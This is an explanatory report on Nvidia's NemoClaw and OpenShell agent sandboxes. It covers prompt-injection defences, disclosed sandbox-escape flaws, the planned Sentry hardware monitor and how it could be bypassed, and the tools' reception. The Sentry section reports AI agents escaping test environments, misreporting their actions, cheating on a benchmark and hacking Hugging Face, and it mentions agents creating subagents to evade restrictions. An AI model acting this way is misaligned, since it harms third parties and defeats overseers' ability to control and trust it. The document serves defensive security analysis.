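These are the developers' own qualitative ratings. The watcher has the best chance of noticing that a salary list is not an invoice. But it gets its information through skills and plugins inside OpenClaw, so an attacker who controlled OpenClaw might be able to mislead it. The watcher also relies on a model, and *ActPlane* (2026), a proposal for enforcing agent rules in the operating system, calls model-based guards "inherently probabilistic".

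A monitor and a sandbox can work together. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents with a layer that can inspect and edit every message between the agent and its model. The developers added this layer before they knew of OpenShell. They think OpenShell might be a much better sandbox than theirs, but note that it lacks this filtering. In their survey of OpenClaw security, Wang and colleagues similarly recommend both using a sandbox and checking that each action still fits the original task.

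**Data tracking.** CaMeL, a research design, plans its tool calls from the user's request alone, so a planted instruction can't add a step to the plan. It also labels each piece of data with its permitted uses. Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public test for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Progent doesn't track data this way, but its rules can restrict what the agent passes to a tool. On the same test, with GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completed tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

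Those drawbacks are modest, but the test, AgentDojo, is dated. Li and colleagues found that its attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that plans before reading anything also struggles with a request such as "deal with whatever this email asks for", and Qu and colleagues point out that writing data rules for every tool is impractical when there are many third-party skills. CaMeL and Progent also assume that no tool is malicious, so their users would still need something like OpenShell to contain one that is.

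A simpler option is to check the contents of each outgoing message. Singh and Srinivasa tried blocking any message that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. Ordinary uploads still worked, but two attacks got through by sending a secret without the rest of its line. They then allowed only content that exactly matched an approved text. This stopped both attacks in a 12-run test, but it also rejected both harmless variations in formatting. A version that ignored such variations accepted the ordinary uploads and still stopped the attacks, but it was tested in only four runs. The same approach would keep the salary list from being sent if the owner had approved the invoice file in advance, but the owner would then have to choose the attachment, which is part of the agent's job.

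## Security flaws found in NemoClaw and OpenShell

By the end of November 2026, Nvidia had disclosed 33 security flaws, 14 in NemoClaw and 19 in OpenShell. Such flaws can let an agent break OpenShell's rules or let an attacker bypass them. This danger is separate from the mistakes an agent can make within the rules, such as emailing the wrong attachment. No attack using any of the disclosed flaws appears to have become public.

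### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-24222, is a public label that Nvidia, government agencies and security companies all use to refer to one known flaw. Nvidia assigns the identifiers for its own products and publishes a severity rating with each one.

The rating is a CVSS score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more as critical. Each score combines eight judgments:

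- Four describe the attack: where it can come from, how difficult it is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something.
- One, called scope, describes whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component.
- Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can change things) and availability.

A formula converts these judgments into a score. For one OpenShell flaw, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) lists an impact of 4.7 and an exploitability of 3.1. The formula adds them to get 7.8, multiplies by 1.08 because the damage can spread, and rounds the result, 8.42, up to 8.5. Scope matters a lot for a sandbox because a sandbox is meant to stop damage from spreading. Nvidia rated two OpenShell flaws 9.9, and both would have scored 8.8 if the damage had stayed within the flawed component.

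The eight judgments don't cover actual attacks, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA assesses separately. CISA recorded exploitation as "none" for one of the flaws rated 9.9, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026). EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. vuln.today's *Openshell* lists an EPSS of 0.5% for each of the two 9.9 flaws and 1.1% for a flaw rated only 6.8.

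Experts can also disagree about a flaw's severity score. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports 77.5% agreement between NVD analysts' judgments and Nvidia's. In one case, the analysts assumed that an attack could come from any network because they lacked the information to confirm Nvidia's narrower judgment. Cybersecurity Help's *Exposure of Sensitive System Information to an Unauthorized Control Sphere* (2026) gives a medium severity rating to a NemoClaw flaw that Nvidia scored at 8.6.

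### The bulletins of April, August and November

Nvidia announced the flaws in three security bulletins. The first, on 28 April, covered two flaws in NemoClaw. The second, on 25 August, covered 12 in NemoClaw and six in OpenShell. stack.watch's *Nemo NVIDIA Nemo* lists both bulletins and all 14 NemoClaw flaws. The third bulletin, on 17 November, covered 13 more flaws in OpenShell, numbered CVE-2026-100970 to CVE-2026-100982, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NVIDIA*.

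This table includes the highest-rated flaws in each product from the first two bulletins:

| Date | Flaw | Product | Affected part | Score | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | CVE-2026-24222 | NemoClaw | Sandbox setup | 8.6 | Before 0.0.18 |
| 28 April | CVE-2026-24231 | NemoClaw | Check on server addresses | 6.3 | Before 0.0.13 |
| 25 August | CVE-2026-65093 | OpenShell | Sandbox | 9.9 | 0 to 0.0.33 |
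| 25 August | CVE-2026-65083 | OpenShell | Sandbox creation | 9.9 | 0 to 0.0.33 |
| 25 August | CVE-2026-65091 | OpenShell | Connection to a gateway | 8.8 | 0 to 0.0.33 |
| 25 August | CVE-2026-65105 | NemoClaw | Local model server setup | 8.1 | 0 to 0.0.25 |
| 25 August | CVE-2026-65081 | NemoClaw | Installation | 8.1 | 0 to 0.0.21 |

Some tracking sites give wider ranges of affected versions. vuln.today lists every version of OpenShell as affected by one of the August flaws, apparently because its data contains a wildcard in place of a version number. OSV's *CVE-2026-65091* (2026) has the same wildcard for another August flaw, but it also includes a list of affected versions, ending at 0.0.33.

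The total of 33 excludes a flaw rated 10 that Nvidia disclosed on 27 October in the NeMo Agent Toolkit, a separate product with a similar name. The total is also a poor way to compare NemoClaw and OpenShell with other software, because people find more flaws in products they examine closely. Nvidia had published 418 flaws across all its products by late November, compared with 174 in all of 2025.

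### The protections that the flaws weakened

The next table groups the 20 flaws from April and August by the protection they weakened. All identifiers begin with CVE-2026, and the scores are in brackets.

| Protection | NemoClaw | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network rules | None | 65093 (9.9), 65083 (9.9), 65092 (8.5), 65086 (6.8) |
| Credentials | 24222 (8.6), 65087 (5.6), 65088 (5.5) | None |
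| Installation and migration | 65081 (8.1), 65084 (8.1), 65097 (7.5), 65082 (7.0) | None |
| Model servers and requests | 65105 (8.1), 65090 (7.8), 24231 (6.3) | 65085 (5.2) |
| Messaging and remote access | 65098 (8.1), 65096 (7.8) | None |
| Commands on the host | 65099 (7.8), 65089 (7.8) | 65091 (8.8) |

**Sandbox and network rules.** CVE-2026-65093 let a program with few privileges escape the sandbox and run code on the host. In CVE-2026-65083, the part of OpenShell that creates sandboxes accepted some inputs it should have rejected. The consequences were similar, though the attacker first had to log in. A third flaw let an attacker run commands outside the sandbox, and a fourth allowed requests to web addresses that the network rules should have blocked.

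Six of the 13 flaws from November also weakened the network rules. Four let requests bypass OpenShell's inspection of web traffic. One could make OpenShell attribute a connection to the wrong program, but only on Kubernetes, which NemoClaw's standard installation no longer uses. The sixth left old rules in force on existing connections after the owner changed the policy. According to Nvidia's documentation, OpenShell closes such connections, so an owner who withdrew a permission mid-task could have wrongly believed the traffic had stopped.

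Three other November flaws matter most to teams that share OpenShell. Two could give an attacker access to other people's sandboxes, and the third let a logged-in user view or change resources without permission.

**Credentials.** The more serious April flaw, CVE-2026-24222, exposed the host's environment variables, which often contain access keys. NemoClaw failed to keep them out of the agent's reach when it created the sandbox, so a planted instruction could lead the agent to read them and send them out without escaping the sandbox. The two August flaws could reveal secrets to someone who already had limited access to the machine. In November, Nvidia disclosed another flaw that could let an attacker on the internal network intercept credentials between the gateway and a sandbox.

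**Installation and migration.** Because of two flaws, NemoClaw downloaded or ran code during installation without properly checking that it was genuine. A third affected its check of a server's certificate, which is supposed to prove the server's identity. Any of the three could have let an attacker run code on the owner's machine. The sandbox offers little protection because much of the installation happens before it exists. The fourth flaw, in the migration command, required an attacker who already had local access.

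CVE-2026-65105 left a local model server open to unauthenticated requests. Owners run local models largely for privacy, so the flaw undermined one of NemoClaw's main selling points. Nvidia says it could disclose information or disrupt service, but eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* reports that an attacker could also alter the agent's model. OpenShell would still apply its rules to that agent, but every decision the agent made within those rules could serve the attacker.

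Nvidia's score doesn't reflect this risk because Nvidia judged that the flaw had no effect on integrity, which seems inconsistent with an altered model. If it had rated that effect as high and kept its other ratings, the score would have been 8.8 instead of 8.1.

Of the other three flaws in this group, one affected the management of NIM, Nvidia's packaged model service, and could let an attacker run commands on the machine. The other two could expose information. One was in a check on the server addresses that NemoClaw accepts, and the other was in OpenShell's handling of model requests. A November flaw could let a program in the sandbox overload OpenShell with model requests.

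**Messaging and remote access.** A flaw in NemoClaw's Telegram bridge could let an attacker run commands and gain higher privileges. According to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw OS Cmd Injection via Telegram Bridge (CVE-2026-65096)* (2026), the attacker needed local access and an account with some privileges, so a stranger could not have taken over the machine just by sending a Telegram message. Weak authentication in the remote-access helper could also let an attacker run code. That attack required neither local access nor an account, but it was more difficult.

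**Commands on the host.** The last three flaws in the table were command injections, in which a program passes text to the operating system and some of it runs as a command. They affected NemoClaw's command-line tool, its status and log commands, and OpenShell's connection to a malicious gateway. Seven of the 33 flaws were of this type, including the ones in the Telegram bridge and NIM. Programmers can reliably prevent command injection, but there is no comparable fix for prompt injection, in which a language model treats data as instructions in a similar way.

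### Nvidia's claim about compromised agents

Nvidia's launch claim that even a compromised agent "cannot override" OpenShell's limits relies on the principle of enforcing those limits outside the agent's process. The disclosed flaws don't undermine that principle, because an attacker who has taken over an agent still has to find a flaw in a separate program, and Nvidia can fix that flaw for every user at once.

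But the claim also depends on each release being reliable, and no version up to 0.0.33 was reliable enough. Nvidia lists the affected versions as starting from 0, so the claim was probably untrue of the software Nvidia was offering when it made the claim.

The score for CVE-2026-65093 assumes that the attacker already has limited access. That is a real obstacle with most software, but a compromised agent in OpenShell's sandbox has that access from the start. Halo Security's *NVIDIA OpenShell Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* reasonably describes OpenShell as unlikely to face the public internet, because it is a local tool. A stranger is therefore less likely to attack it directly, but may still be able to reach the agent through an email or a web page. The agent would then have to carry out the sandbox escape, which is much harder than posting a file to a website.

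The November flaws seem less dangerous, and Nvidia doesn't describe any of them as a sandbox escape. But bypassing a network rule can be enough to leak a private file, so these flaws are also exceptions to the "cannot" claim.

CVE-2026-24222 points to another limit of the claim, since out-of-process enforcement only helps if the rules and the sandbox's contents are right. NemoClaw had set up the sandbox badly, so the agent could leak the host's secrets without overriding anything.

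Nvidia could more accurately say that a compromised agent can't override its limits without exploiting a flaw in OpenShell or the software beneath it. Running OpenClaw inside OpenShell is still considerably safer than running it with the owner's full permissions.

### Reports, fixes and the version problem

Nvidia credits Markus Halvorsen and Elad Luz of Oasis Security with reporting CVE-2026-65105. Nvidia encourages coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before publishing it.

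It is unclear how long Nvidia took to fix the flaws, because the public records show when it reserved and published the identifiers but not when it received the reports. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) says Nvidia reserved that identifier on 21 July, 35 days before publication. That interval can't be treated as the repair time, because companies can reserve identifiers before they know of a flaw. For example, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) gives a reservation date of 21 January, almost eight weeks before Nvidia announced NemoClaw.

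The April fixes were apparently ready when Nvidia published its bulletin. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), an advisory issued on 4 May, lists 0.0.18 and 0.0.13 as the fixed versions.

The dates for CVE-2026-65105 are harder to reconcile. eSecurity Planet reports that Nvidia patched it on 25 August and that it affects versions 0 through 0.0.25. But NemoClaw had reached version 0.0.132 by 9 October. If 0.0.25 was the latest version on 25 August, Nvidia would have had to publish 107 releases in 45 days. Even during a busy stretch in October, it published only about one every two days.

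Version 0.0.25 was therefore almost certainly old when the bulletin came out. Either Nvidia had already fixed the flaw and disclosed it only on 25 August, or later versions were also vulnerable and its list of affected versions is incomplete. The same two explanations are possible for the OpenShell flaws, since their listed range ends at 0.0.33 and NemoClaw's October releases required OpenShell 0.0.116.

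Fixing a flaw before announcing it protects people who update regularly, but it gives everyone else no reason to update quickly. Because NemoClaw and OpenShell are open source, an attacker could study the changed code and work out what Nvidia had fixed. If the August fixes were months old, people running early versions went without a warning for months.

The day after the August bulletin, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), which encourages users and administrators to review Nvidia's information and install any necessary updates.

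### Evidence of attacks

vuln.today found no public exploit code for any of the six OpenShell flaws from August, and none was in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-65084* (2026) still described NemoClaw's certificate flaw as "not known to be exploited" on 25 November. The demonstration for CVE-2026-65105 came from researchers.

*CVE-2026-24222* reports that CISA found no exploitation of the April flaw that exposed environment variables, and lists an EPSS score of 0.04%. But CISA also judged that attackers could automate this attack, but not the sandbox escape. The April flaw could therefore affect more people than the sandbox escape, despite its lower score, if attackers took an interest in it.

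This is encouraging but doesn't prove that nobody was attacked. Few people monitor a personal laptop closely enough to notice a theft, and OpenShell's logs don't record individual file reads or the contents of messages. If an agent leaked a key, its owner might find out only from an unexpected bill.

### What users should update

NemoClaw users should install the latest release that Nvidia recommends rather than settle for 0.0.26. The published version range suggests that 0.0.26 is safe from CVE-2026-65105, but that range is in doubt. Updating is especially important for those who run a local model.

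People who use OpenShell on its own should check Nvidia's November bulletin for the fixed versions. NemoClaw users can't upgrade OpenShell separately, so they should check which OpenShell version their installation uses. If it lacks the November fixes, they should wait for a NemoClaw release that includes them.

The Canadian advisory also covers the DGX Spark, whose owners need version 1.110.13 or later of its system software. Anyone who ran a NemoClaw version earlier than 0.0.18 should consider replacing every key that was in the host's environment variables at the time, including keys for services the agent never used.

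## Monitoring agents from separate hardware with Sentry

On 28 September 2026, a month after disclosing its first sandbox escapes in OpenShell, Nvidia announced the Open Agent Safety Platform. The platform combines OpenShell with Sentry, a planned monitor that would watch agents from a separate chip.

### Why Nvidia added a second layer

OpenShell enforces its rules from outside the agent, but on the same computer. An agent that escaped its sandbox and took control of the computer could stop the supervisor, change the policy or delete the logs. The owner couldn't then rely on OpenShell to reveal the problem.

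*Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) calls OpenShell "watertight", which is hard to reconcile with the two flaws rated 9.9 that Nvidia had just disclosed. Other Nvidia software has failed in a similar way. In 2025, Wiz Research disclosed a critical container escape in the Nvidia Container Toolkit (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory. Now it's building the locks*).

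In its launch post for the platform, Nvidia (2026) notes that agents at several AI labs had broken out of test environments and that some misreported what they had done. It blames a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, and argues that safety requires controls independent of the agent.

Nvidia calls this behavior agent drift. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) lists policy restrictions and missing tools among the causes of drift. A sandbox could therefore provoke some of the behavior it is meant to contain, because an agent that meets a refusal may look for another way to finish its task. This is a good reason to monitor escape attempts as well as try to block them.

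### Vera, Rubin and BlueField

A data processing unit (DPU) is a processor, usually on a network card, that handles networking, storage and security work for a computer's main processor. It runs its own software, so an attacker who takes over the computer's operating system doesn't automatically control the DPU. Nvidia rates its BlueField-4 DPU at 800 gigabits per second, about 800 times the speed of a fast home internet connection.

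The full design is for data centers. Rubin graphics chips run the models, Vera processors run OpenShell and the agents, and BlueField-4 runs Sentry. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang as saying that "agents can think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField".

Companies can use OpenShell without the rest of the platform. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Sentry as an optional layer and reports that developers can extend OpenShell to Arm and Intel processors.

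### How Sentry would check an agent

BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model. This is a good place for a monitor because an agent needs the model to decide each step. In a technical post on Sentry, Nvidia (2026) explains that the monitor can inspect traffic on this path without relying on the agent to report its own behavior.

Two components do most of the work. DOCA Tower is a gateway that inspects traffic in both directions, and DOCA Argus examines the server's memory. (DOCA is Nvidia's software platform for BlueField chips.)

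Suppose a planted instruction leads an agent to exploit a flaw in OpenShell, take over the server and start an unapproved program. Going by Nvidia's description, Sentry would respond roughly as follows:

1. The program contacts the model, and its request has to pass through BlueField-4.
2. DOCA Tower decrypts the request and compares it with the company's policy. It uses Open Policy Agent, a rule engine that OpenShell's logs also name.
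3. DOCA Argus reads selected parts of the server's memory to find out what is running in the agent's container or virtual machine. It doesn't have to trust the server's operating system, which the attacker may have altered.
4. Sentry considers the traffic and the memory together. The request may be going to a permitted model, but the program isn't on the company's approved list of software components.
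5. Sentry isolates the agent and keeps a record on BlueField-4, where software on the server can't quietly change it.

Some of these details come from an AI-generated summary that Nvidia publishes with the post and warns may be incomplete.

Nvidia promises to quarantine an agent within milliseconds, presumably by blocking its traffic. That would cut the agent off from the model, but a script already running on the server might keep deleting files.

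The promised speed also matters less if Sentry checks the traffic too late. At 800 gigabits per second, a server could send 100 megabytes in one millisecond, far more than a stolen key or a list of salaries. To prevent a leak, Sentry has to hold a request until it has finished checking it, which delays the agent. Nvidia plans to use specialized AI models to classify agents' communications, either while the traffic waits or separately from it. Classifying it separately avoids the delay but may reveal a leak only afterward.

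Faster classification would make holding requests more practical. On 1 December, Nvidia (2026) announced that several security companies had run their agent safety models up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX hardware than on existing systems. The figure measures only speed, not how many harmful actions the models catch.

These classifiers could catch mistakes that OpenShell's rules allow. If an agent attached the salary list instead of the invoice to an email, Sentry's fixed rules would probably allow it, just as OpenShell's would. A model that read the whole exchange might detect the mistake, but it would sometimes miss mistakes or block legitimate work. Nvidia says Sentry validates that an agent "operates according to its designed intent", but a probabilistic check can't guarantee that.

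Nvidia is also adding hardware-based file controls with DOCA Vault, part of its storage platform. Nvidia says DOCA Vault helps ensure that only authorized AI workloads can open particular files. This could help companies protect files on shared storage, but it is separate from Sentry's check on model traffic.

The main benefit of a separate chip is that one software flaw is less likely to defeat every control. An attacker who escaped OpenShell would still need to get past Sentry. But both layers could fail together if the company gave them the same bad rule, such as permission to upload files to the wrong service. Sentry is also complex software that has to read hostile traffic, so it may have exploitable flaws.

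### The platform's five principles

Nvidia's launch post lists five principles, again in an AI-generated summary. In plain words, they are:

1. **Verifiable policy.** People should be able to check what the rules allow. OpenShell's policy prover does part of this by looking for risky new access.
2. **Out-of-band enforcement.** The controls should operate through a separate channel that the agent can't reach. Sentry would use a separate chip for this.
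3. **Control of the path to the model.** The agent's model requests should pass through a checkpoint that can refuse them.
4. **Authority matched to visible reasoning.** An agent should get more power only as people can see more of the reasoning behind its actions.
5. **Shared responsibility.** AI labs, companies that use agents, and hardware providers should each handle part of the job.

The second and third principles closely match what Nvidia sells. They are still sensible, and another company could follow them with different hardware.

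The fourth principle is harder to apply because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its decision, and some closed models show users only a summary. A strict reading would give an agent using such a model less authority, however well it performed.

Shared responsibility could also leave nobody clearly responsible. If an agent sent private data to a permitted website, the hardware provider could blame the company's policy, the company could blame the model, and the lab could blame the company for giving the agent too much access. The principle can settle such a dispute only if the parties have already agreed who is responsible for what.

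### Could the platform have stopped the Hugging Face breach?

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Wheatley reports that they worked together, and TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) adds that they were trying to cheat on a benchmark and that they compromised accounts across four services.

Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president of enterprise AI, told reporters, "From what we know, this new security platform could have stopped the breach." His claim assumed that the labs had used the platform in their early evaluations of models. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, includes this quotation but opens with a stronger claim, without this condition, that the system "would have prevented" the breach.

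The reasoning is plausible. An evaluation usually needs only a short list of connections, so OpenShell could refuse everything else. If the agents broke out of OpenShell, Sentry could detect unusual activity and cut them off. According to TechSpot, Nvidia also told Reuters that its tools use mathematical methods to detect agents that create subagents to get around restrictions. That could be useful against a large group, since each agent might do only a small and apparently harmless part of the work.

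But OpenAI's agents were already supposed to be isolated. Another sandbox might have contained them, depending on its settings and how they got out. OpenShell would have helped little if they had used a connection that its policy allowed, and its early versions also had flaws that could let agents escape.

Sentry's classifiers would also struggle with a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents in such a test are supposed to use hacking tools, so a monitor can't treat every attack as misconduct and has to distinguish the assigned target from other people's computers. Strict limits on where agents can connect would help more than judging generally whether their traffic looks malicious.

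Boitano's quoted remarks include no test result, and there doesn't appear to be a public independent test supporting the claim. A useful test would run similar agents in a safe copy of the original environment, with and without each layer, and count the escapes. It would also have to record how many agents could still complete the evaluation, since a sandbox could prevent escapes by blocking everything.

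The Hugging Face example also suits Nvidia commercially. The Straits Times observes that the incidents led to calls for a slowdown in AI development, and that the platform offers a way to prevent breaches without one. Boitano did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to use the platform to monitor their training runs.

Nvidia had also agreed earlier that month to buy Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the purchase is complete. TechSpot describes it as agreed but links to an earlier story with "closes" in its web address, which could mean either that the agreement was signed or that the purchase was completed.

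### What is available and what is planned

EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Starts OpenShell Work and Plans NVIDIA Sentry Link* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to make Sentry available in early 2027, though some descriptions of it use the present tense, as if it were already finished. CrowdStrike, a security company, intends to connect both layers to Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents.

| Part | Latest reported status |
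|---|---|
| OpenShell | Available as open-source software |
| OpenShell reference architecture, a design for the full system | Available since 21 October |
| Sentry | Planned for early 2027 |
| CrowdStrike's connection to OpenShell | Work under way in October |
| CrowdStrike's connection to Sentry | Planned, with no delivery date |

A company can therefore adopt the design now, but until Sentry is available, it has to rely on the software layer to contain an escaped agent.

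According to Gibson, Nvidia also says that running Sentry on BlueField-4 can increase a system's capacity for agents by up to 20%. This is plausible if the chip takes over work that the main processor would otherwise do. Customers will need to weigh that gain against the price of the hardware and any delay from inspecting traffic.

### What a home user gains

For now, someone running NemoClaw on a laptop gains almost nothing from Sentry, because Sentry needs a BlueField-4 chip, which Nvidia designed for data centers.

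Nvidia says that companies can extend the reference architecture to RTX Spark, DGX Spark and DGX Station machines. For owners of these machines, the practical benefit is OpenShell, which NemoClaw already installs. Delgado reports that owners can now link up to eight DGX Sparks, twice the previous limit. This gives models more memory but doesn't put a separate monitor between the agent and its model.

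Using a cloud model wouldn't provide Sentry's protection either. In Nvidia's design, Sentry watches the server where the agent runs. If OpenClaw runs on a laptop and sends requests to a model in a data center, a monitor in the data center can't inspect the laptop's memory or stop the agent from deleting local files. A hosted agent could have Sentry's protection if its provider installed the right hardware, but the owner would have to put the agent's files on somebody else's server.

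Home users may benefit indirectly if work for large companies leads Nvidia to fix more flaws in OpenShell. They can also get a little of the same separation by running NemoClaw on a spare computer and limiting its connections with their router's firewall. An agent that took over the computer wouldn't automatically control the router. But an ordinary router can't read encrypted requests or inspect the computer's memory, so it would be a much cruder barrier than Sentry.

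## Reception and adoption

Few people had used NemoClaw when the first assessments appeared in March 2026, so most focused more on Nvidia's plan than on its software. Reporters and analysts broadly agreed that OpenClaw needed external controls, but they disagreed about how much Nvidia's controls would achieve and who would be able to run them.

### Launch-week verdicts

ZDNET's launch article, excerpted in Briefly's *Nvidia bets on OpenClaw, but adds a security layer*, described OpenClaw's independence and access to personal information as its main drawback and "a significant security risk". Some writers thought Nvidia had already solved the problem. Zuhair (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches NemoClaw to Fix What OpenClaw Broke*, said that Nvidia had "basically fixed" the biggest obstacle to running AI on people's own devices. NemoClaw was still alpha software, however, and Nvidia disclosed the first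 two security flaws in it six weeks later.

The Next Web was more cautious, arguing that no patch could remove the conflict between an agent that needs broad access and a company that can't risk granting it. It also doubted that companies would trust Nvidia with their agents as readily as they had bought its chips.

*Nvidia NemoClaw promises to run OpenClaw agents securely* (2026), first published on CIO.com, correctly predicted that researchers would soon be searching OpenShell for vulnerabilities. But it also said that the privacy router would detect and block attempts by OpenClaw to send sensitive data to the wrong place. The router doesn't detect sensitive content, so a company that relied on this description would have expected protection it didn't have.

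Three analysts at the research firm Omdia raised more practical doubts in TechTarget's *Nvidia NemoClaw, JFrog shore up OpenClaw security* (2026). Torsten Volk said the concept was not unique and that its success would depend on how easily developers could use it. Jim Frey, whom Nvidia had briefed at the conference, said NemoClaw was "not for the average user" because it needed so much computing power. Running a large model at home does require that much power, but NemoClaw itself can run on an ordinary computer with a cloud model. Nvidia had used the DGX Spark and DGX Station as its examples, which probably encouraged the misunderstanding.

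Many of Nvidia's partners sell their own software for managing agents, and Mike Leone expected Nvidia's move into that business to make the relationships awkward. "The overlap is growing and nobody's really talking about it openly yet," he said.

### Setup problems and later fixes

Developers who tried NemoClaw soon complained that it didn't always install. Windows users had some of the worst trouble. In *[BUG] RTX 5070 Ti*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that NemoClaw passed every system check and indicated that it had created a sandbox, but every later command returned the message "sandbox not found".

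Another user had spent hours on the same failure with a different Nvidia graphics chip, and explained the cause:

1. NemoClaw detected the graphics chip and told OpenShell to make it available to the sandbox.
2. OpenShell was then running in a K3s cluster inside a Docker container. Under WSL2, Docker Desktop couldn't pass the chip through to that cluster.
3. The sandbox died as soon as OpenShell had created it, but NemoClaw still reported success.

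The second user got around the problem by deleting what remained of the failed attempt, skipping NemoClaw's setup wizard, and starting OpenShell directly without the graphics option. This worked for the first user. However, it installed OpenShell's simpler ready-made sandbox for OpenClaw, without NemoClaw's tighter default rules, so some of NemoClaw's first Windows users were not really running NemoClaw. By May, Nvidia was advising people in its repository to avoid creating sandboxes this way unless they intended to manage OpenShell separately.

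The second user also reported the bug on GitHub, where the developer mattezell proposed leaving out the graphics option on WSL2 as a fix. The New Guard published a community setup kit in which it labelled the route for cloud models on WSL2 "stable" and the route for using the graphics chip "experimental". Windows users could thus get an agent working fairly easily, but would have had more difficulty running a private local model, one of the main reasons to choose NemoClaw.

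Boxmining's *nemoclaw windows setup guide*, from 19 March, included a manual workaround for sandbox errors, a "Nuclear Reset (if things break)", and steps to stop WSL2 from opening Windows drives or starting Windows programs. Blocking this access is a sensible extra barrier if an agent escapes from its container, though few casual users would think of it.

A Slashdot commenter also criticised the design, calling it "an incomprehensible madhouse of spaghetti", according to an AI-generated report on OpenShell dated 17 March. The discussion had only seven comments, so it is weak evidence of what most developers thought. But the Windows failure in the forum thread came from running one system inside another, which gives the complaint some support.

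Nvidia has since fixed or eased several of the recurring problems:

| Problem | Early remedy | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox dies on Windows with an Nvidia graphics chip | Start OpenShell by hand without the graphics option | Standard installations no longer use K3s |
| Docker is missing or not running | Install or start it by hand | The installer can set up Docker on Linux, and a new command checks the computer first |
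| An old gateway is in the way or sandbox creation fails | Delete the gateway and its stored data | Running setup again reuses a healthy gateway and can replace a broken one |
| User prefers Podman to Docker | Use Docker on a Mac, where Podman didn't work | Some Linux and WSL2 users can choose Podman |
| Computer has less than 8 GB of memory | Set aside disk space as extra, slower memory | Much the same advice |

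The first change removed the cause the forum user had identified, though graphics chips can still fail under WSL2 for other reasons. The command that checks the computer can report that Docker isn't reachable, but it doesn't start Docker or repair anything, according to Nvidia's documentation. In its setup guide, Nvidia also lists a crash in a Kubernetes component as a known issue on some hardware and advises users to run the installer again.

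Linux had the best support, while macOS and Windows still had limitations in May. These forum complaints show what went wrong but not how often, because people rarely post about installations that go smoothly.

### Security specialists

Most security specialists welcomed Nvidia's decision to enforce rules from outside the agent. Their main objection was that companies might think this was enough. Futurum, for example, supported this approach but warned that "enterprises that treat NemoClaw as sufficient governance will be underprotected," as quoted in the AI-generated report.

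Penligent, which sells security products, asked whether NemoClaw changed the real risk for engineers who give OpenClaw real files and credentials. It answered yes in some respects and "very much no" in others.

The harshest early criticism came from Zahra Timsah, the chief executive of i-GENTIC AI, in the CIO.com article. Timsah said that Nvidia was "pulling the center of gravity toward their stack" and that developers would choose NemoClaw for its speed on Nvidia hardware, not because it was better. In Timsah's view, it lacked four things that developers need:

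- **Observability**, or a way to see what an agent is doing. OpenShell recorded connections but not the agent's reasons. NeMo Relay now covers more of this.
- **Policy enforcement.** This was unfair, since enforcing policies was OpenShell's main job from the start.
- **Rollback**, or undoing an agent's actions. NemoClaw can back up an agent's files before a rebuild, but it can't recall an email.
- **Audit trails.** OpenShell had a log, though it still doesn't record individual file reads.

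Timsah's company sells AI governance, so it benefits if customers decide a sandbox isn't enough. But the points about rollback and missing records are sound. Later university tests also gave the skeptics some support, because many attacks on OpenClaw still worked when it ran inside NemoClaw.

JFrog, an Nvidia partner that sells tools for managing software, focused on malicious skills. Yuval Fernbach, chief technology officer of its machine-learning division, told TechTarget about a skill with a program hidden in its README, a file that normally contains only instructions. Once installed, the program contacted an outside service. OpenShell could block that connection if the service wasn't on the owner's list of allowed services, but it wouldn't recognize the skill as malicious. JFrog's answer was a registry that scans skills, which it launched that week as a private test version. The two controls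 would work well together, though JFrog has a commercial interest in saying so.

CrowdStrike made a similar argument in October. Its chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, said, "Guardrails alone won't stop an adversary," EconoTimes reported. Bernard was promoting Falcon Guardian, which would add agents' prompts, model exchanges and actions to CrowdStrike's wider threat monitoring.

Many of the named security critics sell products to use alongside NemoClaw or instead of it. Several of their arguments are still right, but there are few detailed public opinions from people who run security for a company and have nothing to sell.

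### OpenClaw's developers and rival products

OpenClaw's developers have supported NemoClaw. Peter Steinberger endorsed it at the launch, and the OpenClaw Foundation has praised it since. Nvidia says in *Nemotron Labs* that it is working with Steinberger and other OpenClaw developers to address potential vulnerabilities. The developers' support is informed by their close knowledge of OpenClaw's weaknesses, but they also benefit from NemoClaw. Nvidia gives them engineering help, and a safer way to run OpenClaw makes the project easier to recommend to companies.

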